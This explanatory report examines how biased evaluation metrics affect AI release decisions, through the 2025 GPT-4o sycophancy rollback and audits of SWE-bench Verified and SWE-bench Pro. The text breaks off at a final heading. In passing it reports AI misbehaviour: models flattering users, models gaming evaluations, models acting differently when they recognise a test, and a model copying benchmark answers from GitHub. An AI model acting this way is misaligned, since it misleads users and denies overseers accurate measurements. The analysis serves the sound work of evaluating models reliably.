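# Keeping known-biased evaluation metrics out of AI release and deployment decisions

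## What is a known-biased metric, and what part can it play in a release decision?

Before releasing a model, AI developers test it on mathematics and programming, check whether it will help someone cause harm, and study how a sample of users responds to it. These evaluations produce metrics, which are numbers that summarise how the model did on a test, in a user experiment or in a survey. The property a metric is meant to measure, such as coding ability or honesty, is its construct. Some metrics have a systematic error, so they are too high, too low, or too high for only one kind of model. A metric is known-biased when there is evidence of such an error, and not just of random scatter.

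Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that safety tests inform decisions including whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards ship with it. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that companies choose which coding tools to buy using the same scores that developers use to promote new models.

Evidence that a metric is biased does not alone settle what to do about it. The error may be too small to affect the decision, or it may cancel out in the comparison the decision depends on. Even when the error matters, a rule against using the metric may fail in practice, so whether a metric is biased, whether the bias affects the decision, and whether a rule would work are separate questions.

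### How a developer reviews a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a detailed public account of a model review. The company wrote it in May, after withdrawing an update that had made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning too eager to please the user. OpenAI had by then shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each a bundle of smaller training changes. It described four kinds of check that a candidate update went through.

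Offline evaluations test a model on fixed sets of questions and tasks, without users. OpenAI's covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the company treated the results as a proxy for how useful the model would be to its users. In spot checks, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", experts inside the company talk with the model to see whether it responds sensibly and to catch what the automated tests and user experiments miss.

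Safety evaluations check whether the model meets a minimum standard. In May 2025, OpenAI's dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user could do with the model's help, but also covered its answers in high-stakes conversations, such as those about suicide or health. For its most capable models, OpenAI added tests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also added red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

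The small A/B test comes after the safety checks. It gives two groups of users different versions and compares their thumbs up and thumbs down, their preferences between two answers shown side by side, or their patterns of use. Somebody then has to decide whether to release the new version. In April 2025, that meant choosing between good user ratings and the unease of some expert testers.

That description is a year and a half old, but the kinds of evaluation involved have not changed much. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI combines automated tests with expert review and that Google DeepMind pairs automated assessments with manual red teaming. Companies still do much of this testing internally, so outsiders usually learn the scores but not how much each one counted in the decision.

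### Four roles for a metric

A score's weight in a release decision depends on the role the developer gives it. If a blocking metric falls on the wrong side of a threshold, that alone stops the release. OpenAI's tests for malicious use were blocking metrics in 2025.

Other metrics are weighed with the rest of the evidence. No single value settles the decision, but a good or bad one can change it, as the A/B ratings did for GPT-4o. The weighing can be very loose. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi wrote of Anthropic's risk assessments for Claude Mythos 5.2 that "a bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe", and asked what higher number would have triggered the next threshold for biological risk, while agreeing with Anthropic that the model had not reached it. When a metric blocks a release at a stated threshold, anyone can work out whether a 5-point error would have changed the outcome. Bias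 is harder to trace when a metric is only weighed, because even the people who made the decision may not know whether such an error would have changed it.

A monitor-only metric is one that staff track but may not use on its own to justify a release. In a May 2025 post, OpenAI said it had used its evaluations of hallucination (confident false statements) and deception "more to track overall progress" than to block launches, which is close to monitor-only use. It promised to start treating such behaviour as a reason to block launches.

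A retired metric no longer plays any part in release decisions. The best-known example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced in February that the company had stopped reporting scores on it, after an audit found faulty tests and leaked solutions. The announcement did not commit OpenAI to stop computing the scores, which would have been a stronger commitment.

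The first two roles are decisive uses, in which the metric's value can change whether, when or how a developer releases a model. The last two roles are not supposed to affect those decisions.

### Bias and noise

Every score contains error, and the error has two parts:

observed score = true score + bias + random error

The true score here is what a faultless version of the same test would give. Random error varies between runs or samples of questions and averages out over many of them, but repeating the measurement does not reduce bias.

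Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards before releasing any model that solves at least 60% of the tasks in a test of hazardous skills. The model under review truly solves 65%, but the automatic grader is too strict and rejects 15% of its correct answers. The model therefore scores about 55% (0.65 × 0.85 = 0.5525), nearly 10 points too low, and the developer can release it without the extra safeguards.

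A bigger test would not have helped. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula for the standard error, the typical size of the random error in a score, on a test with pass-or-fail tasks: the square root of s(1 − s)/n, where s is the score and n is the number of tasks. The standard error is about 2.2 points with 500 tasks and about 0.7 with 5,000. The 95% confidence interval narrows from roughly 51–60% to 54–57%, and both intervals exclude the true value of 65%. This model would score under the line about 1% of the time on an unbiased test of 500 tasks, about 98% of the time on the biased test of the same size, and practically always on the biased test of 5,000 tasks. The larger test is more reliable, in the sense that a repeat would give nearly the same result, but this only increases confidence in the wrong verdict.

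*UniCode* (2025), a paper on machine-generated programming problems, works through a milder case in which 6% of the tasks are faulty and a model solves 80% of the sound tasks and half of the faulty ones. The expected score is then 78.2%, a bias of 1.8 points. Going from 500 to 5,000 tasks cuts the standard error from 1.82 to 0.575 points but leaves the bias at 1.8, so bias replaces noise as the bigger worry.

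The paper's general formula is short. If a is the share of faulty tasks, p the model's true success rate on sound tasks and q its success rate on faulty ones, the expected score is (1 − a)p + aq. Turned round, this gives a correction:

p = (score − aq) / (1 − a)

It is exact only if a and q are known. *UniCode* suggests checking a random sample of tasks to put an upper limit on a, and running trivial programs through the test to see how often they pass by accident, which bounds q. Since the bias can never exceed a, the paper concludes that a benchmark with a small share of faulty tasks remains trustworthy. That seems fair when the share is 6%, but the limit helps little with SWE-Bench Pro, the harder coding benchmark that OpenAI at first recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken,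 which would allow an error of up to 30 points.

The noise term can also be wrong. Miller's formula assumes that the questions are independent, but often they are not, for example when several concern the same passage of text. On one reading-comprehension test, Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and its examples include a tool-use test with 20. If a model got all 20 right, the formula would give a standard error of zero.

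### Which way the error points

The strict grader in the example made the model look weaker than it was. Whether that is a problem depends on how the developer uses the score. If an advertisement for a coding assistant reports 55% for a model that should have scored 65%, customers get a somewhat better product than the company promised. In a test for hazardous capability, the same 10-point error can lead the developer to release a dangerous model.

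The same benchmark can be used in both marketing and risk assessment. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) tied the benchmark to the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, in which the ability to complete software engineering tasks was a key component of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. Scores on the benchmark also became standard in launch announcements across the industry. Tests that reject working code lower these scores, so they made models look less capable in the announcements and less risky in the risk assessment.

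Overstatement has the opposite effects. A score that is too high misleads buyers, but in a hazard test it only leads the developer to add unnecessary safeguards or delay release. For metrics on which a high value is reassuring, such as honesty or the refusal of harmful requests, overstatement is the dangerous error. In each case, the main concern is bias that makes release look safer than it is.

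Critics think that hazard tests err in the wrong direction, by underestimating what models can do. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* attributes this to weak elicitation, meaning that the leading developers put too little effort into drawing out a model's best performance. This makes underestimation plausible, but the essay adds that the companies share too little for outsiders to tell how large it is.

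Sometimes even the direction of the bias is hard to establish, because several errors act at once. On SWE-bench Verified, over-strict tests lowered scores and leaked solutions raised them. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel, and the net effect will differ from model to model.

### When two models are compared

A release decision often depends on whether the new model is better, or safer, than the one it replaces. Constant bias, an error of the same size for every model compared, doesn't affect that comparison, but differential bias, which varies between models, can reverse the result.

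| | Model A | Model B | In the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 50 | 48 | A, by 2 |
| Both scores 10 points too low | 40 | 38 | A, by 2 |
| Only B's score 4 points too high | 50 | 52 | B, by 2 |

In the second row, the bias of 10 points disappears on subtraction, although it would still distort a check against a fixed threshold. In the third row, a bias less than half that size gives the wrong model the higher score. Adding tasks also makes this false lead look more certain. If both models take the same 5,000-task test and their results on individual questions correlate at 0.5, the value in one of Miller's illustrations, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points. The 95% interval for B's lead then runs from 0.6 to 3.4 points, so the false lead is statistically significant.

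OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a case close to the second row. OpenAI compared how models behave in tests with how they behave in real use, and found that models which reason a lot about how they are being assessed respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. The test therefore overstated misbehaviour. Models that scored better on it still tended to do better in production, though OpenAI claimed only that the evaluation retained useful signal. A developer could reasonably use such a metric to judge whether a new model is an improvement, but refuse to use it for a pass mark.

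A flaw that affects every model in the same way can still bias their scores by different amounts. The grader that rejects 15% of correct answers lowers a true score of 65% by almost 10 points, but a true score of 40% by only 6. The gap between the two models shrinks from 25 points to about 21, and their order stays the same. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), written for social scientists who use language models to label texts, similarly notes that error that preserves the relative ranking may leave an estimated relationship largely intact, even though the scores no longer correspond clearly to their intended scale.

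Rankings do flip in real data. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) tested seven small open models on eight benchmark tasks, using both the original questions and 20 natural variations of each. Accuracy on the original wording differed systematically from accuracy on the variations, and whether it was higher or lower depended on the model and the task. On one task, a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters beat its 4-billion-parameter sibling on the original questions, and a smaller Qwen model beat a larger one. On the varied questions, the larger model won in both pairs, as one would expect. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, far fewer than those whose release a frontier developer would find difficult to decide, so the result doesn't establish how often such reversals happen among frontier models.

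### Where the bias comes from

Six sources account for most of the known cases.

- Faulty grading can push a score either way. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced wrong labels mainly to construction rules that marked a response correct for meeting a formal requirement when it was not the better answer. Other errors came unchanged from older datasets, and some questions had no single best answer to begin with.

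- Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, raises scores. It does so unevenly, since developers train on different material; The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* noted that it can make rivals' models look better and skew rankings.

- Saturation sets in when models score so high that a test no longer separates them or rules anything out. Claude Opus 4.6, by now several models old, reached about 100% on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench when it had 30 attempts per task, as *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* recounts. A stronger successor can score no higher, so the test understates the difference between them, down to zero.

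- Gaming by the model means getting the points without doing the task. The testing company Gray Swan found rates between 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. The figure for Astra rests on 25 scenarios, and a rate of gaming there does not translate directly into inflated points on some other test. But a spread that wide makes it unlikely that the resulting bias is constant.

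- Recognition of the test by the model may change its behaviour in either direction. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic reported neither the direction nor the size of the effect. Until somebody measures that, there are good grounds to suspect the audit's results of bias and no way to say whether they are too favourable or too harsh.

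- Raters' preferences colour any metric built on human approval. User feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", as OpenAI put it, and in April 2025 the company had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data both to train the GPT-4o update and to judge it in the A/B test.

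## How did a biased signal help carry a ChatGPT launch in April 2025?

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, known internally as HH, was one of many versions its engineers had built, each with a slightly different training recipe. OpenAI chose the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety to test with users, who preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reported this in The New York Times, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

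### From launch to rollback

OpenAI gave the dates in its May post-mortem, and the newspaper investigation adds some detail.

- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI began rolling out the update.
- Friday 25 April: The rollout finished. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.
- Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April: Staff watched early usage and feedback while users complained publicly about absurd flattery. One of them asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage.
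- Monday 28 April: OpenAI started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected reports from users, including one in which ChatGPT told a person that it was proud of them. The person had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement after the rollback.

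The rollback restored a model that was still biased, so part of the problem was older than HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries recount that OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, even though Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. If OpenAI had gone back further, it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### How user ratings entered training

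OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include measures of correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect how the model behaves. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

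OpenAI did not publish the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an answer has quality q and contains an amount of flattery f. The primary reward is q − f, so it penalises flattery, while the reward from user ratings is q + 3f. If the user ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the total is:

(1 − w)(q − f) + w(q + 3f) = q + (4w − 1)f

Training discourages flattery when w is below 0.25 and encourages it when w is above 0.25. At a weight of 0.2, each unit of flattery lowers the score by 0.2 points, while at 0.3 it raises the score by 0.2 points. A small change in w can therefore reverse the direction of training, even though the primary signal is unchanged and user ratings also reward quality.

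OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model sycophantic. It had also seen ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) independently supports the suspicion about memory. It tested 14 models at Meta and found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer internal verdict, that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. Outsiders cannot check either explanation. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

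### Why the A/B test could not expose the bias

The A/B test measured which model users liked, so it rewarded flattery for much the same reason as the thumbs data did. In the example, approval in the test is again q + 3f, so the new version's lead over the old one is the gain in quality plus three times the gain in flattery. If flattery rises by one unit and quality falls by two, the new version still wins by one point. A version that gained one point in quality and no flattery would win by the same margin, so the test result can't distinguish the two.

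Training had created this differential bias. OpenAI rewarded flattery, so the new version differed from the old one in the property that skews user ratings. Choosing the highest-rated of several candidates makes the bias worse, because among versions of equal quality the most flattering one wins. OpenAI relied partly on user approval to train the candidates, pick HH from among them and justify its launch, so these steps did not provide three independent pieces of evidence.

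To catch the problem, OpenAI needed a measurement whose error did not grow as the model became more flattering. Its offline evaluations might have provided one, but none of those used for deployment decisions tracked sycophancy. The expert testers were better placed to notice it because OpenAI had not trained the model to please them in particular.

After the rollback, OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if users tire of flattery, but they may keep coming back for it. HH had also done well on daily return, which is a longer-term measure than the thumbs-up. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use chatbots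 more, but the finding is a good reason not to treat heavy use as proof of benefit.

### The decision to launch

Before the launch, the update had good offline and A/B test results, but some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the deployment process. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and a week later called this the wrong decision.

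Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be literally true if the Slack discussion never became a formal test finding. But if the employees are right, people at OpenAI had identified the specific fault before the launch, and "slightly off" understates what they knew. In July, Georgetown Law still listed as open questions who approved the release and what score would have stopped it.

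### Was the bias known beforehand?

Researchers had documented the general problem by 2023. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Anthropic, analysed crowd workers' choices between 15,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used GPT-4 to label the answers for 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected the choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, but no single feature shifted that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

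A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions. The preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 had learned partly from human choices. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. ChatGPT's users were probably easier to flatter than these raters, who did not hold the misconceptions, because the users were rating answers to their own claims.

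Bhattacharjee and colleagues later measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a set of ratings from five countries. In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The preference for validation was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. The researchers conclude that these results weaken the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

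It does less to justify relying on the A/B test. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is the most like OpenAI's situation, and there the gap reached 23.4 points when users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters. In Community Alignment, the gap for the same kind of claim was slightly negative. The Chatbot Arena gap also rose from 7.8 points in low-stakes conversations to 16.3 in high-stakes ones. The bias can therefore be small on average but large in the conversations where flattery does the most harm.

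*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examines sycophancy across the training stages of three open model families. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, generally added the most. On one test, later training on preferences reduced sycophancy in two families and raised it by 3.3 points in the third. Preference data therefore need not be the main source of sycophancy. But these models were not trained on live ratings from a chat product, and the finding does not contradict OpenAI's diagnosis of one particular update.

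By April 2025, OpenAI had enough evidence to treat user approval as a known-biased metric. Besides the published research, its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. But OpenAI had no estimate of how much of HH's lead came from flattery.

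### The case for listening to users

The decision is defensible. Expert testers are a small group of employees with their own tastes, and by OpenAI's account their complaint was vague. If a few such impressions could overrule every test, the company would sometimes block updates that improved the product for millions of people. OpenAI has not published how often its testers had worried about earlier updates that turned out fine, so we cannot tell how much weight their unease deserved in April.

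User approval is also evidence. OpenAI pointed out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users know better than any tester whether an answer solved their problem, and discarding their ratings altogether would remove a check on models that give correct but useless answers.

The defence is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI could also have delayed the launch and tested the suspicion. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues had released test sets, including one that compares an assistant's feedback on the same text when the user claims to have written it and when the user denies it. Such a test would probably not have caught everything wrong with HH, but it could have replaced a vague impression with a measurement that did not depend on user approval. For an update to personality and general helpfulness, a short delay would have done little harm.

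### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also said it would give spot checks more weight, improve its offline and A/B tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and explain the known limitations of even small updates. Readers can partly check these promises against OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models.

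The sycophancy evaluation appeared within about three months. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the two main GPT-5 models scored 0.052 and 0.040, where lower is better. OpenAI also improved its method in early A/B tests by measuring sycophancy directly in a sample of answers, instead of asking users what they liked. The prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

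However, OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If that score and the evaluation miss the same subtle kinds of flattery, the evaluation will look good for the same reason the A/B test did in April. OpenAI does not explain in the card how much the score and the evaluation overlap. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, raises a similar worry that such training teaches a model to flatter users without their noticing, but grants that subtler flattery was a large improvement in the short term.

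Published sycophancy scores then became hard to find. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) have none, and neither do the safety evaluations in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). OpenAI may still run the test internally. The cards do cover the related topics of emotional reliance and mental health, but a model can praise a bad business plan without making anyone dependent on the model.

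It is harder to tell whether behaviour problems now block launches, because OpenAI may never publish a system card for a blocked model. In the published cases, OpenAI released models despite mixed results. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the version it replaced, both in offline tests and in the A/B test, though the A/B result had low statistical confidence. OpenAI launched it and promised to investigate. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm in two kinds of offline test, but OpenAI said it had seen no increase in undesirable answers during online experiments.

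Those experiments counted bad answers, so they did not share the bias of user approval. But OpenAI had warned in the GPT-5.1 card that such answers are so rare, and A/B tests so small, that the measurements have wide error bars. Failing to see an increase is therefore weak evidence that there was none. OpenAI's stated safeguards went further for GPT-6 Astra. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* lists a blocking alignment evaluation before even internal use. However, OpenAI introduced it alongside protections for a model with dangerous cyber capabilities, which is a different situation from blocking a chatbot update for flattery.

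OpenAI has at least partly kept its promise on communication. It updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 and published a safety report on the update, *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), but not until 27 October. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* accompanied a later incremental release. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, which resembles the promised volunteer phase but was not open to ordinary users. The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 Instant system cards do not mention spot checks, so they don't show whether OpenAI now gives expert testers more weight.

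The commercial reasons for trusting user approval remain. Some users found GPT-5 colder than its predecessor. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

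## How are a benchmark's tasks and grading audited?

Automatic grading does not depend on whether users like the answers, but the grading program can still be wrong. To find out how often, auditors check the benchmark task by task. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instructions passes and every other solution fails. In an item-level audit, auditors look for tasks where a correct solution fails or an incorrect one passes. OpenAI's 2026 audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro were both item-level audits.

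### How a SWE-bench task is built and graded

SWE-bench tasks come from open-source projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, where someone reported a problem and a developer later submitted a fix with tests that check it. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix. It must write its own fix, or patch, without seeing the tests or the developer's patch, called the gold patch.

A program then runs two sets of tests. The first set failed on the old code and should now pass, which would indicate that the patch fixed the problem. The second set passed on the old code and should still pass, which would indicate that the patch broke nothing else. The model solves the task only if its patch passes both sets.

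The developer wrote the tests to confirm one particular fix, so the tests may check details that the bug report never mentions. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example in which a date-entry form crashes when someone enters a huge year. The only change requested in the bug report is to stop the crash, but the tests pass only if the form returns the exact text "0-0-0". A patch that returns what the user typed, as the form already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the tests.

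OpenAI knew about this problem when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. It had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three of them rating each task. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three had a severe complaint about it, which eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the 500 tasks OpenAI selected from the remainder, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. OpenAI acknowledged that easier tasks might explain part of the increase.

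### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from limits in the models or flaws in the benchmark, so it audited the 138 tasks that o3, one of its older reasoning models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged.

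The engineers found material flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks. OpenAI published only percentages, but the numbers of tasks follow from them.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 audited tasks | Number of tasks | Share of all 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

A narrow test accepts only one way of writing the fix. In a task from the code-checking tool Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so any solution that uses another name fails immediately. A wide test checks for things the description did not ask for. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes a single bug, but the developer's original change fixed three, and the tests cover all of them.

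The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited tasks. Models tend to fail tasks that reject correct answers, so an audit of failed tasks finds a higher rate of flaws than an audit of the whole benchmark would. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks.

Even 16.4% is a lot for a benchmark on which the best models score around 80%. If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best score at the time, so scores could rise very little as models improved on the legitimate tasks.

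Other audits of SWE-bench Verified give different figures. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) checked 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved. They judged 14 of the 40 invalid and estimated that 5–10% of the whole benchmark was invalid. Aggarwal and Hu had two AI models rate all 500 tasks and flagged the 23% that both models rated as too strict. They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of 30 leading systems solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the systems solved. This supports the view that OpenAI had picked an unusually bad part of the benchmark.

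METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found a much lower figure. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, reviewed a small sample of patches that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch in only one of the 27 tasks sampled. With so few tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 18%. METR also checked whether the tests had rejected a valid patch, while the other audits checked whether they could, so METR's figure leaves out unfair tasks where the model's patch was bad anyway.

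To estimate how many points systems lose to the strict tests, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests on flagged tasks and then regraded 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% now passed. Counting those patches as correct would give each of the 30 leading systems 33 to 60 more solved tasks, or 6.6 to 12 points. The strict tests therefore seem to cause differential bias, since some systems lose up to 5.4 points more than others. Part of the gain is probably spurious, because 29% of comparable failed patches also passed when the researchers forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither AI judge had flagged.

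### Checking for contamination

OpenAI first suspected contamination because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the problem description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the web framework Django added this parameter around version 4.1. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, about as much as the industry's progress in the preceding six months.

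A model can pass such a task without having seen the answer, since it may guess the right name from the project's conventions. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges flagged four tasks that human reviewers had rated fine. Nearly all leading systems solved these tasks, apparently because they tended to make the choices that the tests required.

Auditors can look for contamination more directly by prompting a model to reproduce details of a task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description, gold patch and tests, and let it question another model for 15 turns to find out what that model had memorized. The models tested were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. An AI judge rated how much specific information each answer revealed. In the most serious cases, another judge checked that GPT-5's questions had not revealed too much, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples they published.

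All three models could recall details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced the essential change in a gold patch when given a short piece of the problem description. Gemini recited a problem description and its fix when given only the task's ID. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model recalled or how many points this added to its score, so nobody can use the result to correct the scores. A model's failure to recall a task would not have shown that the task was uncontaminated, because a model can benefit from material it cannot recite.

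Contamination especially helps a model when the tests are narrow. A good programmer can pass a test that accepts any correct fix without having seen the original, but when a test requires a function name that the task doesn't state, remembering the name can decide the result. OpenAI found evidence that models that had seen the problems were more likely to succeed for this reason.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

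SWE-bench Pro comes from the data company Scale AI. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February after finding less contamination in it than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete gold patch. The announcement did not mention a comparable review of SWE-bench Pro's tests. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI published the results of a full audit in July.

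1. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
2. AI agents based on OpenAI's coding tool Codex investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them judge whether a developer could have worked out an unstated requirement. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
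3. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task. They formed an opinion before looking at the automated analysis, and disputed cases went to further review. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

The engineers' judgements overlapped with 74% of the fault categories that the agent review assigned. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two counts. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it.

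If either estimate is right, a score of 80.3% must include points from broken tasks. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score 72.6%, so at least 7.7 points came from broken ones. By the engineers' count, 65.9% of the tasks are sound, which raises the minimum to 14.4 points. If the model solved only 90% of the sound tasks, the two figures would be about 15 and 21 points.

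Part of the explanation is that a broken task can be too easy. One of OpenAI's fault categories was tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. The agent review put 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks in this category, and it was the category the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of tasks. Even if the model passed all of these tasks, at least 3.6 points of its score by the agent review's figures, or 5.0 by the engineers', must have come from tasks with other faults, such as overly strict tests or misleading instructions.

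Models may have earned some of those points by guessing well or remembering the answer, but some also looked answers up. Dan and colleagues report that one frontier model copied gold patches word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied answers from the projects' change histories. OpenAI's February check for memorised answers could not have detected this copying, because a model can download a solution without having memorised it.

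### Wrong answers that pass

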